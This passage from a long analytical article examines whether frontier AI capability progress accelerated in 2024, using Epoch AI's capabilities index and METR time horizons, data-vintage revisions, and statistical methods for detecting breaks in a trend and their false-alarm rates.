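|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| o1 | 140.7 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 149.6 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| Points a year, GPT-4 to o1 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Points a year, o1 to GPT-5 | 14.1 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Slope ratio | 1.66 | 1.29 | 1.23 |

None of the scores moved by more than 3 points, but o1 is where the two slopes meet, so raising its score makes progress before it look faster and progress after it look slower. An increase of 2 points, with small changes elsewhere, cut the apparent acceleration from 66% to 23%. The uncertainty within a single vintage is even larger. In the September data, the 90% interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7. If the other two scores stay fixed, the bottom of that interval gives a slope ratio of 1.70 and the top gives 0.99,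 which means no acceleration.

A fit to all the records is steadier than a calculation from three models because errors in individual scores partly cancel. But errors near the suspected break matter most, and there may be only two or three records nearby.

Revisions to the most recent scores can also change the latest estimated rate of progress. Between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the frontier rose at 14.1 points a year according to the December data and at 10.8 according to the September data.

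The index fixes the scores of its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 20 points apart, so every vintage shows progress of 17.7 points a year between their releases. If new results showed a smaller gap between the two models than Epoch AI had thought, the index would keep them 20 points apart and stretch all the other gaps instead. A slope in points a year therefore depends partly on the scale, while a ratio of slopes does not.

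**Dates get revised too.** The December table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a release date of 24 May 2024. The early edition and the September 2026 data both list two versions, one from May 2024 that scores 126 or 127 and one from September 2024 that scores 132 or 133. The December table seems to have combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. This gave the model a record in May 2024 that it should not have had, and raised the frontier by about 4 points until Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in June and by 2 points for the rest of the summer. The error falls just after 8 April 2024, the breakpoint that Epoch AI estimated from these data.

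**Changes of method.** The September data still used the older statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new method as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new method also brings new choices, such as how to treat scores of exactly 100%. The model can't handle them, so Epoch AI lowers them to 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9%, taken at face value, puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would put it 44 points above. The full model combines many scores and is less sensitive than this, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the choice matters.

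A change of method can easily look like a change in progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The trend fitted to the September data gives about 168 for November, with a 90% prediction interval whose upper end is about 174. If the new record was calculated with the Bayesian version, some of the excess may come from the change of method. To find out, an analyst would have to recalculate the old trend with the new method.

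METR's series is no steadier. In the older figures that Epoch AI reproduced in December 2025, the horizons of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 5.4, 137 and 289 minutes. In METR's January 2026 table, which uses a larger set of tasks, they are 3.5, 214 and 320 minutes. In the older figures, the horizon doubled 1.9 times a year up to GPT-5 and 3.6 times a year afterwards, which looks like a sharp acceleration, but in the newer ones the rate fell from 2.5 to 1.9. Neither comparison is reliable on its own, because the older interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. In March 2026, METR made a correction that cut the values of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, which also lowered the recent slope.

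Anyone who announces a turning point should name the data vintage they used and keep a copy of it. Without old copies, nobody can tell whether a rule would have worked at the time or works only on later, corrected data.

### Do gains on the index carry over to real work?

An index could measure something that matters little outside tests, even if it is stable, broad and easy to predict from. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism, cover only part of economically useful work, and use set-ups that differ from those of commercial products. Benchmark scores also leave out speed and price, which affect whether anyone uses a model.

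Companies can also train their models to score well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that this may inflate some scores, and a later copy of its FAQ adds that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to do it more. That difference would have had little effect on the frontier series so far, because closed models set all its records. But if every leading company began to train harder for benchmarks, the index would rise faster without a matching speedup in what models can do in real work.

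Even real gains in ability may not carry over to practical work, because most jobs need several abilities at once. Suppose a task requires both mathematics and reliable use of office software. A large gain in mathematics would raise the index, but the model would still fail the task if it couldn't use the software reliably. If its software skills improved later, practical work would speed up when the index did not.

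The best evidence that the ECI carries over to real work is its link with time horizons. Many of METR's tasks resemble pieces of a software engineer's job, and the ECI predicts success on them better than release dates do. But they are still tests, with clear instructions and automatic marking. The evidence against this includes the OpenAI series that Naam cites, which grew much more slowly than benchmark trends implied. That series measures real research tasks, which are closer to what people care about, but it covers only one company for four months.

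An analyst could next compare the index with tests built from paid work, such as GDPval (professional tasks) and the Remote Labor Index (freelance projects). Epoch AI now uses both as inputs to the index, so some of their agreement with it is built in. To test whether the index ranks models by their usefulness for work, the analyst could refit it without these tests and check how well it predicts models' scores on them. Testing the index's turning points would require work-based scores that span several years and contain a turning point of their own.

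| Check | What a failure would mean | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts time horizons of held-out models | The index measures only skill at its own tests | Passed, with about ten models held out |
| Predicts horizons better than release date does | The index mostly tracks the calendar | Passed on the December 2025 data |
| Predicts scores on its own benchmarks | One number is too few | Mostly passed, on the data used for fitting |
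| Has no second dimension | A change in what companies train for could look like a turning point | Failed, though the second dimension is small |
| Bends at the same time in separate fields | The bend belongs to one skill | Not yet tried with Epoch AI's domain indices, which can't show it |
| Stays the same when a benchmark is split | The scores depend on how publishers package their tests | Failed for the original method |
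| Gives the same slope under identical test conditions | Part of the trend comes from set-ups or spending | Not yet tried |
| Keeps its scores across vintages | Old comparisons become unreliable | Mostly passed, with changes of up to 3 points |
| Keeps its slope ratio across vintages | The size of an acceleration depends on when the analyst downloads the data | Failed in the three-model comparison |
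| Turns when real work turns | Turning points in the index may not matter | Not yet tried, for lack of a long series on real work |

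## How is a break detected, and how often is the alarm false?

A series that rises at a steady rate can look bent on a chart simply because its scores contain errors. To judge whether a bend is real, analysts usually compare a single straight line with a model that allows one change of slope:

y_i = a + b t_i + d × max(0, t_i − τ) + e_i

- y_i is the score of record i, and t_i is its release date.
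- a is the level at the start, and b is the slope before the break.
- τ is the breakpoint.
- d is the change in slope, so the later slope is b + d and the slope ratio is (b + d)/b.
- e_i is the error.

Ordinary least squares estimates a, b and d for any given τ. When τ is unknown, a computer fits the model at every candidate date and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

This line can bend but not jump, so a level shift may look like a slope change. Fitting a separate line on each side of τ allows for a jump but adds one parameter.

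### Why searching for the best date exaggerates the evidence

The Chow test compares one line through all the data with two separate lines that meet or jump at a given date. Its statistic is

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/2] / [S₁/(n − 4)]

where S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of scores. The 2 is the number of extra parameters, and the 4 is the total number in the two lines. Suppose that 18 records give S₀ = 60 and that the best pair of lines gives S₁ = 38. F is then 4.05. The usual 5% threshold for data of this size is 3.74, so the break looks significant.

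But that threshold is correct only for a date chosen without looking at the data. Here the computer picked the date with the largest F. If it had tried ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5%. Testing only one date doesn't help if the analyst picked it because the chart seemed to bend there. Even when the date is fixed in advance, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

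A **sup-F test** corrects for this by using the largest F as the test statistic and comparing it with a threshold calculated for the largest of many F values. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) traces the idea to Richard Quandt in 1960 and its general theory to Donald Andrews in 1993. The search normally leaves out about 15% of the data at each end, because a break there would leave one of the two lines with too few points. Some software skips the correction. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) describes a tool that searches for the best break dates and then applies ordinary F thresholds, so it will find too many breaks.

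**Resampling.** Published sup-F thresholds are approximations for long series. Boldea and Hall recommend always calculating the threshold from the data instead, because simulations show that this works better in small samples. One version goes as follows:

1. Fit a single line to the whole series and keep the errors.
2. Flip the sign of each error at random and add the errors back to the line. This gives an artificial series with no break.
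3. Run the full search on the artificial series and note the largest F.
4. Repeat this several hundred times or more, and count how often the artificial F is at least as large as the real one.

If 250 of 1,000 artificial series gave an F of 4.05 or more, the p-value in the example would be 25%, which is weak evidence of a break. Flipping the sign of each error preserves its size, so the method still works if scores became noisier over time. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' research judgement, used 3,000 resampled series to test for a break.

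**The Bai-Perron method.** To look for several breaks, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron first test for no breaks against one or more, up to a maximum that is usually five. If that test finds a break, they test one break against two, then two against three, and so on. Each step can produce a false positive, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% threshold for each of the five tests to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% or less. The computation is quick because the program can fit each possible segment once and then find the best combination. A series of 18 records has only 171 possible segments.

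A common shortcut is to find the largest break first, then look for another. Casini and Perron report that this can fail for breaks in a linear trend, the kind that matters for AI. An analyst who suspects breaks in both 2024 and 2025 should therefore estimate the two dates together.

**Information criteria.** These add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly a model fits. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

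BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

where S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses 2k in place of k ln n, and for both, lower is better. In the example, the single line has two parameters and the broken one has five, including the date. The break improves the fit term by 8.2. AIC charges 6 for the three extra parameters and so prefers the break, while BIC charges 8.7 and narrowly prefers the line.

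Information criteria can also compare a broken line with a smooth curve, but they don't give a false alarm rate. Ge and colleagues found that their two-component model had lower error than METR's exponential, but they say the comparison is not rigorous because raw errors include no penalty for extra parameters. Epoch AI avoided this problem by scoring eight curves on their predictions of held-out results.

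A test can also establish that a slope changed without showing when it changed. According to Casini and Perron, the usual confidence intervals for a break date are too narrow when the break is small. A more accurate method exists, but its intervals can be so wide that they cover the whole sample.

### Watching a series as it grows

The methods above suit a single decision about a finished series. If someone reruns them after every model release, each run is another chance for noise to trigger an alarm, so the actual false alarm rate rises above the stated one. Sequential methods set a threshold that accounts for repeated checks.

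The simplest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each new record, the analyst takes the gain since the last one, subtracts the gain expected at the old rate, and divides by the typical error to get z_t. The running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and the alarm goes off when S_t passes a threshold h. The allowance k cancels small surprises, and the total never falls below zero, so a slow period in the past can't hide a later acceleration. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, surprises of 1.2, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.5 bring the total to 0.7, 1.1, 2.2 and 3.2. The fourth record sets off the alarm, although no single gain was remarkable. A higher h gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The analyst can choose it by simulating series that have no break.

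CUSUM also works on past data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies it to the share of the variation between models that a single factor explains on four benchmarks. It finds a break in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004 from 10,000 random shuffles of the series. The paper acknowledges that each value shares all but one of its data points with the next, and that the shuffling test can flag a trend as a break. Shuffling destroys any trend, so a series that rises steadily will almost always look unusual beside its shuffled copies, even without a break.

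Bayesian changepoint detection instead gives a probability that the rate has changed. Suppose an analyst assumes a 5% chance of a change before each new record, and the next three gains are each three times as likely under a faster rate as under the old one. The probability that the rate has changed rises to 14%, then 40%, then 69%. Full versions track every possible date for the last change. Unlike a Markov-switching model, they can allow each new period to have a rate never seen before. Frequent checking does no harm if the starting assumptions are right. But those assumptions include how often the rate changes and by how much, and AI's history has only one or two possible examples to estimate them from.

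There is also a limit to how fast any method can work. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement in AI research as it happens. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor. Under steady exponential progress, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. Under acceleration, each one raises the logarithm of that rate by ℓ. The observer knows the starting rate and ℓ, and decides only once. To keep both kinds of error at 5%, the observer needs about

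3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements when ℓ is small. With the feedback strength that Li and colleagues use as an illustration, ℓ is 0.27 if each improvement doubles capability, and the formula gives about 8 improvements. If each adds 10%, ℓ is 0.037 and the number is about 29.

Real observers need more, since they see model releases rather than improvements and have to estimate the old rate. Li and colleagues think that not knowing the starting rate would by itself raise the number by about 59%, though they haven't proved it. They prove that no fixed amount of data is enough to detect every acceleration, however small. Anyone monitoring for acceleration therefore has to state the smallest change they mean to detect.

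### The Rosetta Stone simulations

Ho and colleagues tested their own detection method on artificial data, where they knew whether progress had really sped up. A typical simulation had these parts:

- **Models.** About 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Their capability rises in a straight line until a break, for example at the start of 2027, and then rises faster. Each model's capability also includes random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units in the example given.
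- **Benchmarks.** There are 30, and their difficulty rises at the models' original rate throughout.
- **Scores.** Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. Scores near 0% or 100% are left out, for example those below 5% or above 95%.

The method estimates capabilities from the scores alone, focuses on the frontier models, and fits a broken line with one unknown breakpoint. It reports an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold.

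Ho and colleagues tried accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, and noise from half to four times the baseline level. In some runs every model sped up, and in others only a quarter did. (Their appendix gives somewhat different settings, with accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and a share of 10%.)

With baseline noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, which surprised Ho and colleagues.

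They then simulated progress with no acceleration. The method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

The fast detection and the frequent false alarms probably have the same cause. A slope estimated from a few months of data varies widely, so it can pass the threshold soon after a real acceleration but also when nothing has changed. The rule uses only the slope ratio and doesn't account for its uncertainty. Some of the quick detections may therefore have been due to chance, which would also help explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little.

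Real data are also sparser at the frontier than the simulated data. In the runs where every model accelerated, 10 to 15 new models would appear close to the trend in two to three months. The ECI frontier has gained only about five records a year since GPT-4, or roughly one every two to three months. The runs in which only some models accelerated are more realistic after the break, but all models in them still followed the same trend before it.

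### What an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm depends on how common real accelerations are, as well as on the false alarm rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the periods under observation contain a real acceleration and that the method catches 90% of them. Of 1,000 periods, the method flags 90 of the 100 that contain an acceleration. With a false alarm rate of 38%, it also flags 342 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or about one in five, are right.

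| False alarm rate | Right if 10% of periods have an acceleration | Right if 30% do | Right if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 89% | 95% |
| 14% | 42% | 73% | 87% |
| 38% | 21% | 50% | 70% |
| 54% | 16% | 42% | 63% |

An alarm still doubles the probability of an acceleration, from 10% to 21%, so it can justify a closer look. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it cuts the probability from 10% to under 2%. With the same 10% prior, an alarm would be right at least half the time only if the false alarm rate were no higher than 10%.

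If a second series had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, an alarm from both would raise the probability of a real break to about 38%. The errors of the ECI and the time horizon aren't independent, because the two series cover many of the same models and the current ECI uses time horizons as an input.

Applying the method repeatedly raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If an analyst applied it to four separate periods without an acceleration, that chance would be 85%. If the periods overlapped, the chance would be lower, but still above the 38% for a single period.

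### Looking for growth in the acceleration

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes looking for a "jolt", which is more extreme than a change of slope. In a jolt, the third derivative of capability is positive, so the acceleration is increasing. To find one, an analyst would smooth a benchmark series, fit a flexible curve, differentiate it three times, and test whether the third derivative stays above zero.

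Orban asks for benchmarks with about five years or more of history and scores fine-grained enough to estimate derivatives. Each round of differencing increases the error. If four equally spaced scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gain between two neighbouring scores has an error of 1.4 points, and the third difference, which uses all four, has an error of 4.5 points.

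In Orban's simulations, a detector that combined several criteria found 95% of jolts when noise was low and 85% when it was high, with false alarm rates of 5% and 15%. Even at high noise, an alarm would be right 39% of the time with the same 10% prior, nearly twice as often as with the average false alarm rate of Ho and colleagues. But the two sets of simulations had different data and targets, so this doesn't show that Orban's method is better. Orban hasn't tested it on real AI data and says that suitable series don't yet exist.

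A jolt also doesn't correspond to a turning point. Ordinary exponential growth has a positive third derivative, although its doubling time never changes. Steady exponential growth in METR's horizon would therefore count as a jolt when measured in minutes, but not on a logarithmic scale. A series whose yearly gains are 10, 20, 30 and 40 points is accelerating, yet its third derivative is zero. The broken line is better suited to dating a lasting change in the rate, and it needs less data.

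### Placebo dates

Another safeguard is to test dates when nothing notable happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) did this for 2022, using American AI patents and Google searches for AI-related terms. Four months contained milestones: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight served as placebos. For each month, the paper compared a single model of the surrounding two years with separate models of the year before and the year after.

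February, a placebo month, had the highest score, 0.358. April, the month of DALL-E 2, was second with 0.130, contrary to the statement in the text that no milestone reached the top three. November, when ChatGPT came out, ranked 11th of 12. Milestones averaged −2.09 and placebos −2.26, so the test gave no reason to think that any milestone had caused a break. An analyst who had tested only April might have concluded that DALL-E 2 had caused one.

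We can learn little about AI capability from this result, because patents and searches measure other things, and patents appear long after the work behind them. The test was also weak, since with eight placebos, even a single milestone that ranked above them all would have a p-value of one in nine. Neighbouring months share 23 of their 24 months of data, so the eight placebos are also far from independent. But analysts can use the same idea with capability scores. Before attributing a break to a particular model or training method, they can count how many other dates would have given an equally large change in slope.

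### What AI data do to these tests

The ECI frontier had 18 records from GPT-4 to September 2026. That is too few for the Chow test in the tool from *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection*, which requires at least 20 observations, but enough for its Bai-Perron test, which requires at least 10.

The frontier is a running maximum, so it favours overestimated scores, and this bias grows as companies release more models. If five models have the same true capability and their scores have independent errors of 2 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With 20 such models it will be about 3.7 points too high, so the frontier rises by 1.4 points without any progress. Ordinary resampling misses this effect and can produce a "frontier" that falls. A better check simulates all the models and then picks out the records, as Ho and colleagues did.

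Break tests usually assume that errors are unrelated, or related only between neighbouring dates. But the ECI estimates all its scores together, so an error about one benchmark affects every model tested on it. If the index estimates a new benchmark's slope 20% too low, the gaps between models measured mainly by that benchmark will look 25% too large. Those will mostly be the newest models, so progress will appear to have sped up when the benchmark was introduced. To include this uncertainty, the analyst has to vary the underlying benchmark scores and refit the whole index each time, rather than resample the finished series.

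**Breaks near the end.** If the search for a break skips the first and last 15% of 18 records, at least three records must follow any candidate break. With only three, the new slope is very uncertain. The interval around Claude Fable 5's score implies an error of about 2 points. If every record has an independent error of that size and records are 0.2 years apart, a slope fitted to three records has a standard error of about 7 points a year, and one fitted to six has a standard error of 2.4. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the increase would be only twice the standard error after three records, before counting the uncertainty in the old slope and the break date. After six records, about a year's worth, it would be nearly six times the standard error.

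## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Several analyses find that the best AI models began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024. The most quoted date for the change is April, but the usual explanation is reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September.

That date comes from Ho and colleagues, who applied the detection method from their simulations to real models. They found a breakpoint in April 2024 (a chart caption gives March). The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, or about 8 and 16 ECI points. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the 2 they required to report an acceleration. The shortfall matters little because the threshold is only a round number. Even a ratio above 2 would have been weak evidence, since the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none.

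Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis repeated the search on the ECI, using 149 models released since December 2021, of which 17 had set records. It fitted a line with one bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with a rise of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate, 13 to 18 for the later one and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio.

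The bent line also did better than a straight line after a penalty for its extra parameters. Its AIC was 5.2 lower and its BIC 3.4 lower. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference to a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as likely under the bent line as under the straight one. This would raise the probability of a bend from 10% to 39%, or from 50% to 85%, depending on how likely a bend seemed beforehand.

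As a further check, Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the records, with replacement. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%, so the bend probably doesn't depend on one or two models. But this resampling doesn't show how often a steady trend with equally large errors would seem to bend. Sampling with replacement also favours the more flexible curve, because a record drawn twice counts as two separate pieces of evidence.

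The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the first three of the 17 records, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, which came out within eight weeks of each other in the winter of 2021–22. Without them, the same calculation puts the break in mid-March 2024, with progress of about 4 points a year before it and nearly four times that rate after it. Epoch AI itself urges caution about scores from before 2023.

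### Eight curves and four measures

The December analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one. A smooth curve might have fitted the data equally well, in which case there would be no turning point to put a date on. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore compared eight curves on four measures of capability.

Two of the four measures were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two for the study.

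**The mathematics index** combines results on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena, a collection of competition problems. It uses the same S-curve and the same two anchor models as the ECI, but gives each question its own difficulty and slope. A penalty on extreme slopes keeps 95% of slopes within a factor of 10 of the median.

**The WeirdML index** comes from version 2 of WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Guessing earns some marks, and on some questions full marks are out of reach, so Epoch AI first rescales each result:

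p′ = max(0, (p − guessing rate) / (highest achievable score − guessing rate))

If guessing earns 20% and the highest achievable score is 90%, a raw score of 55% is halfway between them and becomes 50%. The rescaled scores then go into the same kind of model.

For each measure, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only the records, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two were daily series, one repeating the current record and one interpolating between records. The candidate curves, with t as time in years, were:

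| Curve | Equation | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet, whichever has the lower BIC | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
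| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Since the time horizon is already in logarithms, an exponential there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this until it had used all the data. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

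Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve depended on a few observations by dropping each one in turn, or each block of 10% of the days in a daily series. It also counted another curve among the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. This roughly shows which curves are close to the best, but Epoch AI doesn't present it as a formal test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and this held for all four ways of preparing the data. The reasoning split predicted best across those three, although other accelerating curves also did well on each. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

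Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML may differ because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and its first cut-off is in January 2025, four months after they arrived. A change in September 2024 would therefore be hard to detect in it.

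The reasoning split succeeded partly because Epoch AI chose the candidates in 2026, knowing how important reasoning models had become. The test shows that the split describes the period well, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include that curve and so could not have used it to predict the change.

### How a jump moves the date

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis fits the two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, to newer data. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other line rises 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points.

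A line that can bend but not jump will date a sudden jump too early, because it has to start climbing months before September to reach the higher level by then. The line for reasoning models, if extended backwards, meets the line for other models in early February 2024, seven months before the public could use a reasoning model. The December method would therefore find a break in roughly spring even if nothing had changed until September.

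The 17 records in Epoch AI's December data aren't enough to tell whether AI progress sped up in 2024. The table compares five shapes fitted to these records, with rates and jumps in ECI points. A lower AIC is better.

| Shape | Rate before | Rate after | Jump | Squared error | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 10.9 | – | 237 | 48.8 |
| Bend on 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | – | 138 | 43.6 |
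| Bend on 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | – | 159 | 44.0 |
| Jump on 12 September 2024, same rate | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 161 | 44.2 |
| Jump on 12 September 2024, new rate | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 133 | 43.0 |

All four alternatives beat the straight line, but their AICs lie within 1.2 of each other. The AICs for September treat the date as known because it comes from the release of the first reasoning models. Estimating the date would add 2 to each of these AICs, and the alternatives would still be close. The table also includes a pure level shift, which would not be a turning point.

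Most of the squared error comes from the oldest records. Without the first three, the best fits are a bend in mid-March (a squared error of 33) and a jump in September with a faster rate afterwards (29). A level shift alone (99) and a bend in September (81) fit much worse. This makes the case for a lasting change of rate much stronger, but it doesn't settle whether the change came in March or September.

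Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. This doesn't rule out a jump in September 2024, because Epoch AI calculated the interval on the assumption that the frontier never jumped.

### Progress before reasoning models

Non-reasoning models also sped up in spring 2024, so the jump does not explain all of the speed-up. In the September 2026 data, their record rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in under eleven months from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5. A line through the eight records from April 2024 onwards rises by about 11 points a year, which is closer to the reasoning models' 14 than to the 6 that Epoch AI gives for the whole non-reasoning series.

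A change in training methods could explain a speedup in 2024. According to Epoch AI, companies made several related changes within a few months: they let models use more computation per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and built models that write out intermediate steps. Companies could have used more reinforcement learning on ordinary models before releasing any that reasoned at length. In that case, the change would have started in spring, and its most visible product would have come out in September. Outsiders can't check this because they know too little about how companies trained these models.

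GPT-4 may account for some of the apparent acceleration. If it was unusually good for its time, or if the index overestimates it, progress would seem to slow over the following year and then speed up when it returned to normal. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score in the September data runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were 123, the record would have risen by about 4 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, instead of 1.3. That is still well below 11, so an error of this size would explain only part of the change.

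The December table wrongly includes a record for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also moved the date slightly. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June record moves the best date for a bend from 8 April to 13 May and raises the ratio from 1.85 to about 2.

### Do two series agree?

If METR's time horizons also accelerated, that would support the acceleration found in the ECI. Ho and colleagues note that, according to Kwa and colleagues, the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's data, a 40% rise in the growth rate from October 2024, and considers it consistent with the ECI result.

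The two series agree only loosely. Epoch AI found breaks in them six months apart, and the rise in the ECI is about twice as large as the rise in METR's series. The first reasoning models also affected the two series differently. The ECI record went from 130.0 to 136.6 when o1-mini came out. In METR's older figures, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, against 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier, a smaller gain than the seven-month trend would have predicted. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, then reached 30 minutes in October.

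The measures are also not independent. The mathematics index shares several benchmarks with the ECI, and both, like the time horizon, concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes both fields convenient for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in skills whose results are harder to check.

### Could the tests have caused the bend?

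Gregory Lewis's *General capability* offers a more radical explanation, that a change in the tests may have caused the apparent speed-up in both series. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. By his estimate, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Models also moved from METR's single-step tasks to its longer projects at about the time their progress seemed to speed up.

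The other two measures fit this account loosely. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope, involves no switch to steeper tests and shows no acceleration. The mathematics index has one benchmark from before 2024, and its slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the later ones. That difference is smaller than in the ECI, and Lewis thinks the index's bend may be smaller too. He considers the evidence far from conclusive, since genuine acceleration would also fit it.

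The ECI adjusts for each benchmark's slope, so steep benchmarks alone should not produce a bend in it, but errors in the estimated slopes could. Without the penalty that holds slope estimates down, Lewis finds the newer benchmarks about twice as steep as the older ones, rather than 1.5 times. If the true ratio were 2, the index would exaggerate gaps measured on the newer benchmarks by a third relative to gaps measured on the older ones. Correcting for this would cut an 85% acceleration to about 39%, but slope estimates made without the penalty are unreliable, which is why the penalty exists. METR's series is more exposed to this problem because its method fits one curve to a model's results on short and long tasks together.

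Comparing companies partly tests whether the scale stretched above a score of about 130. If it did, every company's best score should rise faster after reaching that level. In the September 2026 data, the industry record rose by 4 points a year between the releases of Claude 2 (July 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), and by nearly 16 a year from then until the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic's best score rose by 11 points a year in the first period and 13 in the second. It passed 130 with little change of pace, which suggests that the scale didn't stretch there. But Anthropic's earlier rate depends on Claude 2's score, which is uncertain. If that score were at the top of its 90% interval, Anthropic's rate would have doubled from the first period to the second.

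This comparison doesn't rule out a change in what the index measures. If the new benchmarks gave more weight to mathematics and reasoning, they would have favoured OpenAI's models, which specialised in those skills, over Anthropic's. The speedup in those skills would then be real, but the index would overstate the speedup in AI generally. An analyst could check by refitting the index with a fixed mix of subjects, or with only the benchmarks that existed before 2024. The older benchmarks are close to saturation, though, so the second refit would measure the newest models poorly.

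### How firm are the acceleration and its date?

The evidence for an acceleration is fairly strong in mathematics and coding. The acceleration appears in three measures, with the data prepared in different ways, and Epoch AI's 14-point line for reasoning models continues to June 2026, so the faster pace was not short-lived. The evidence is much weaker for AI capability in general, because the measures provide little evidence about other skills and the one differently designed test shows no change.

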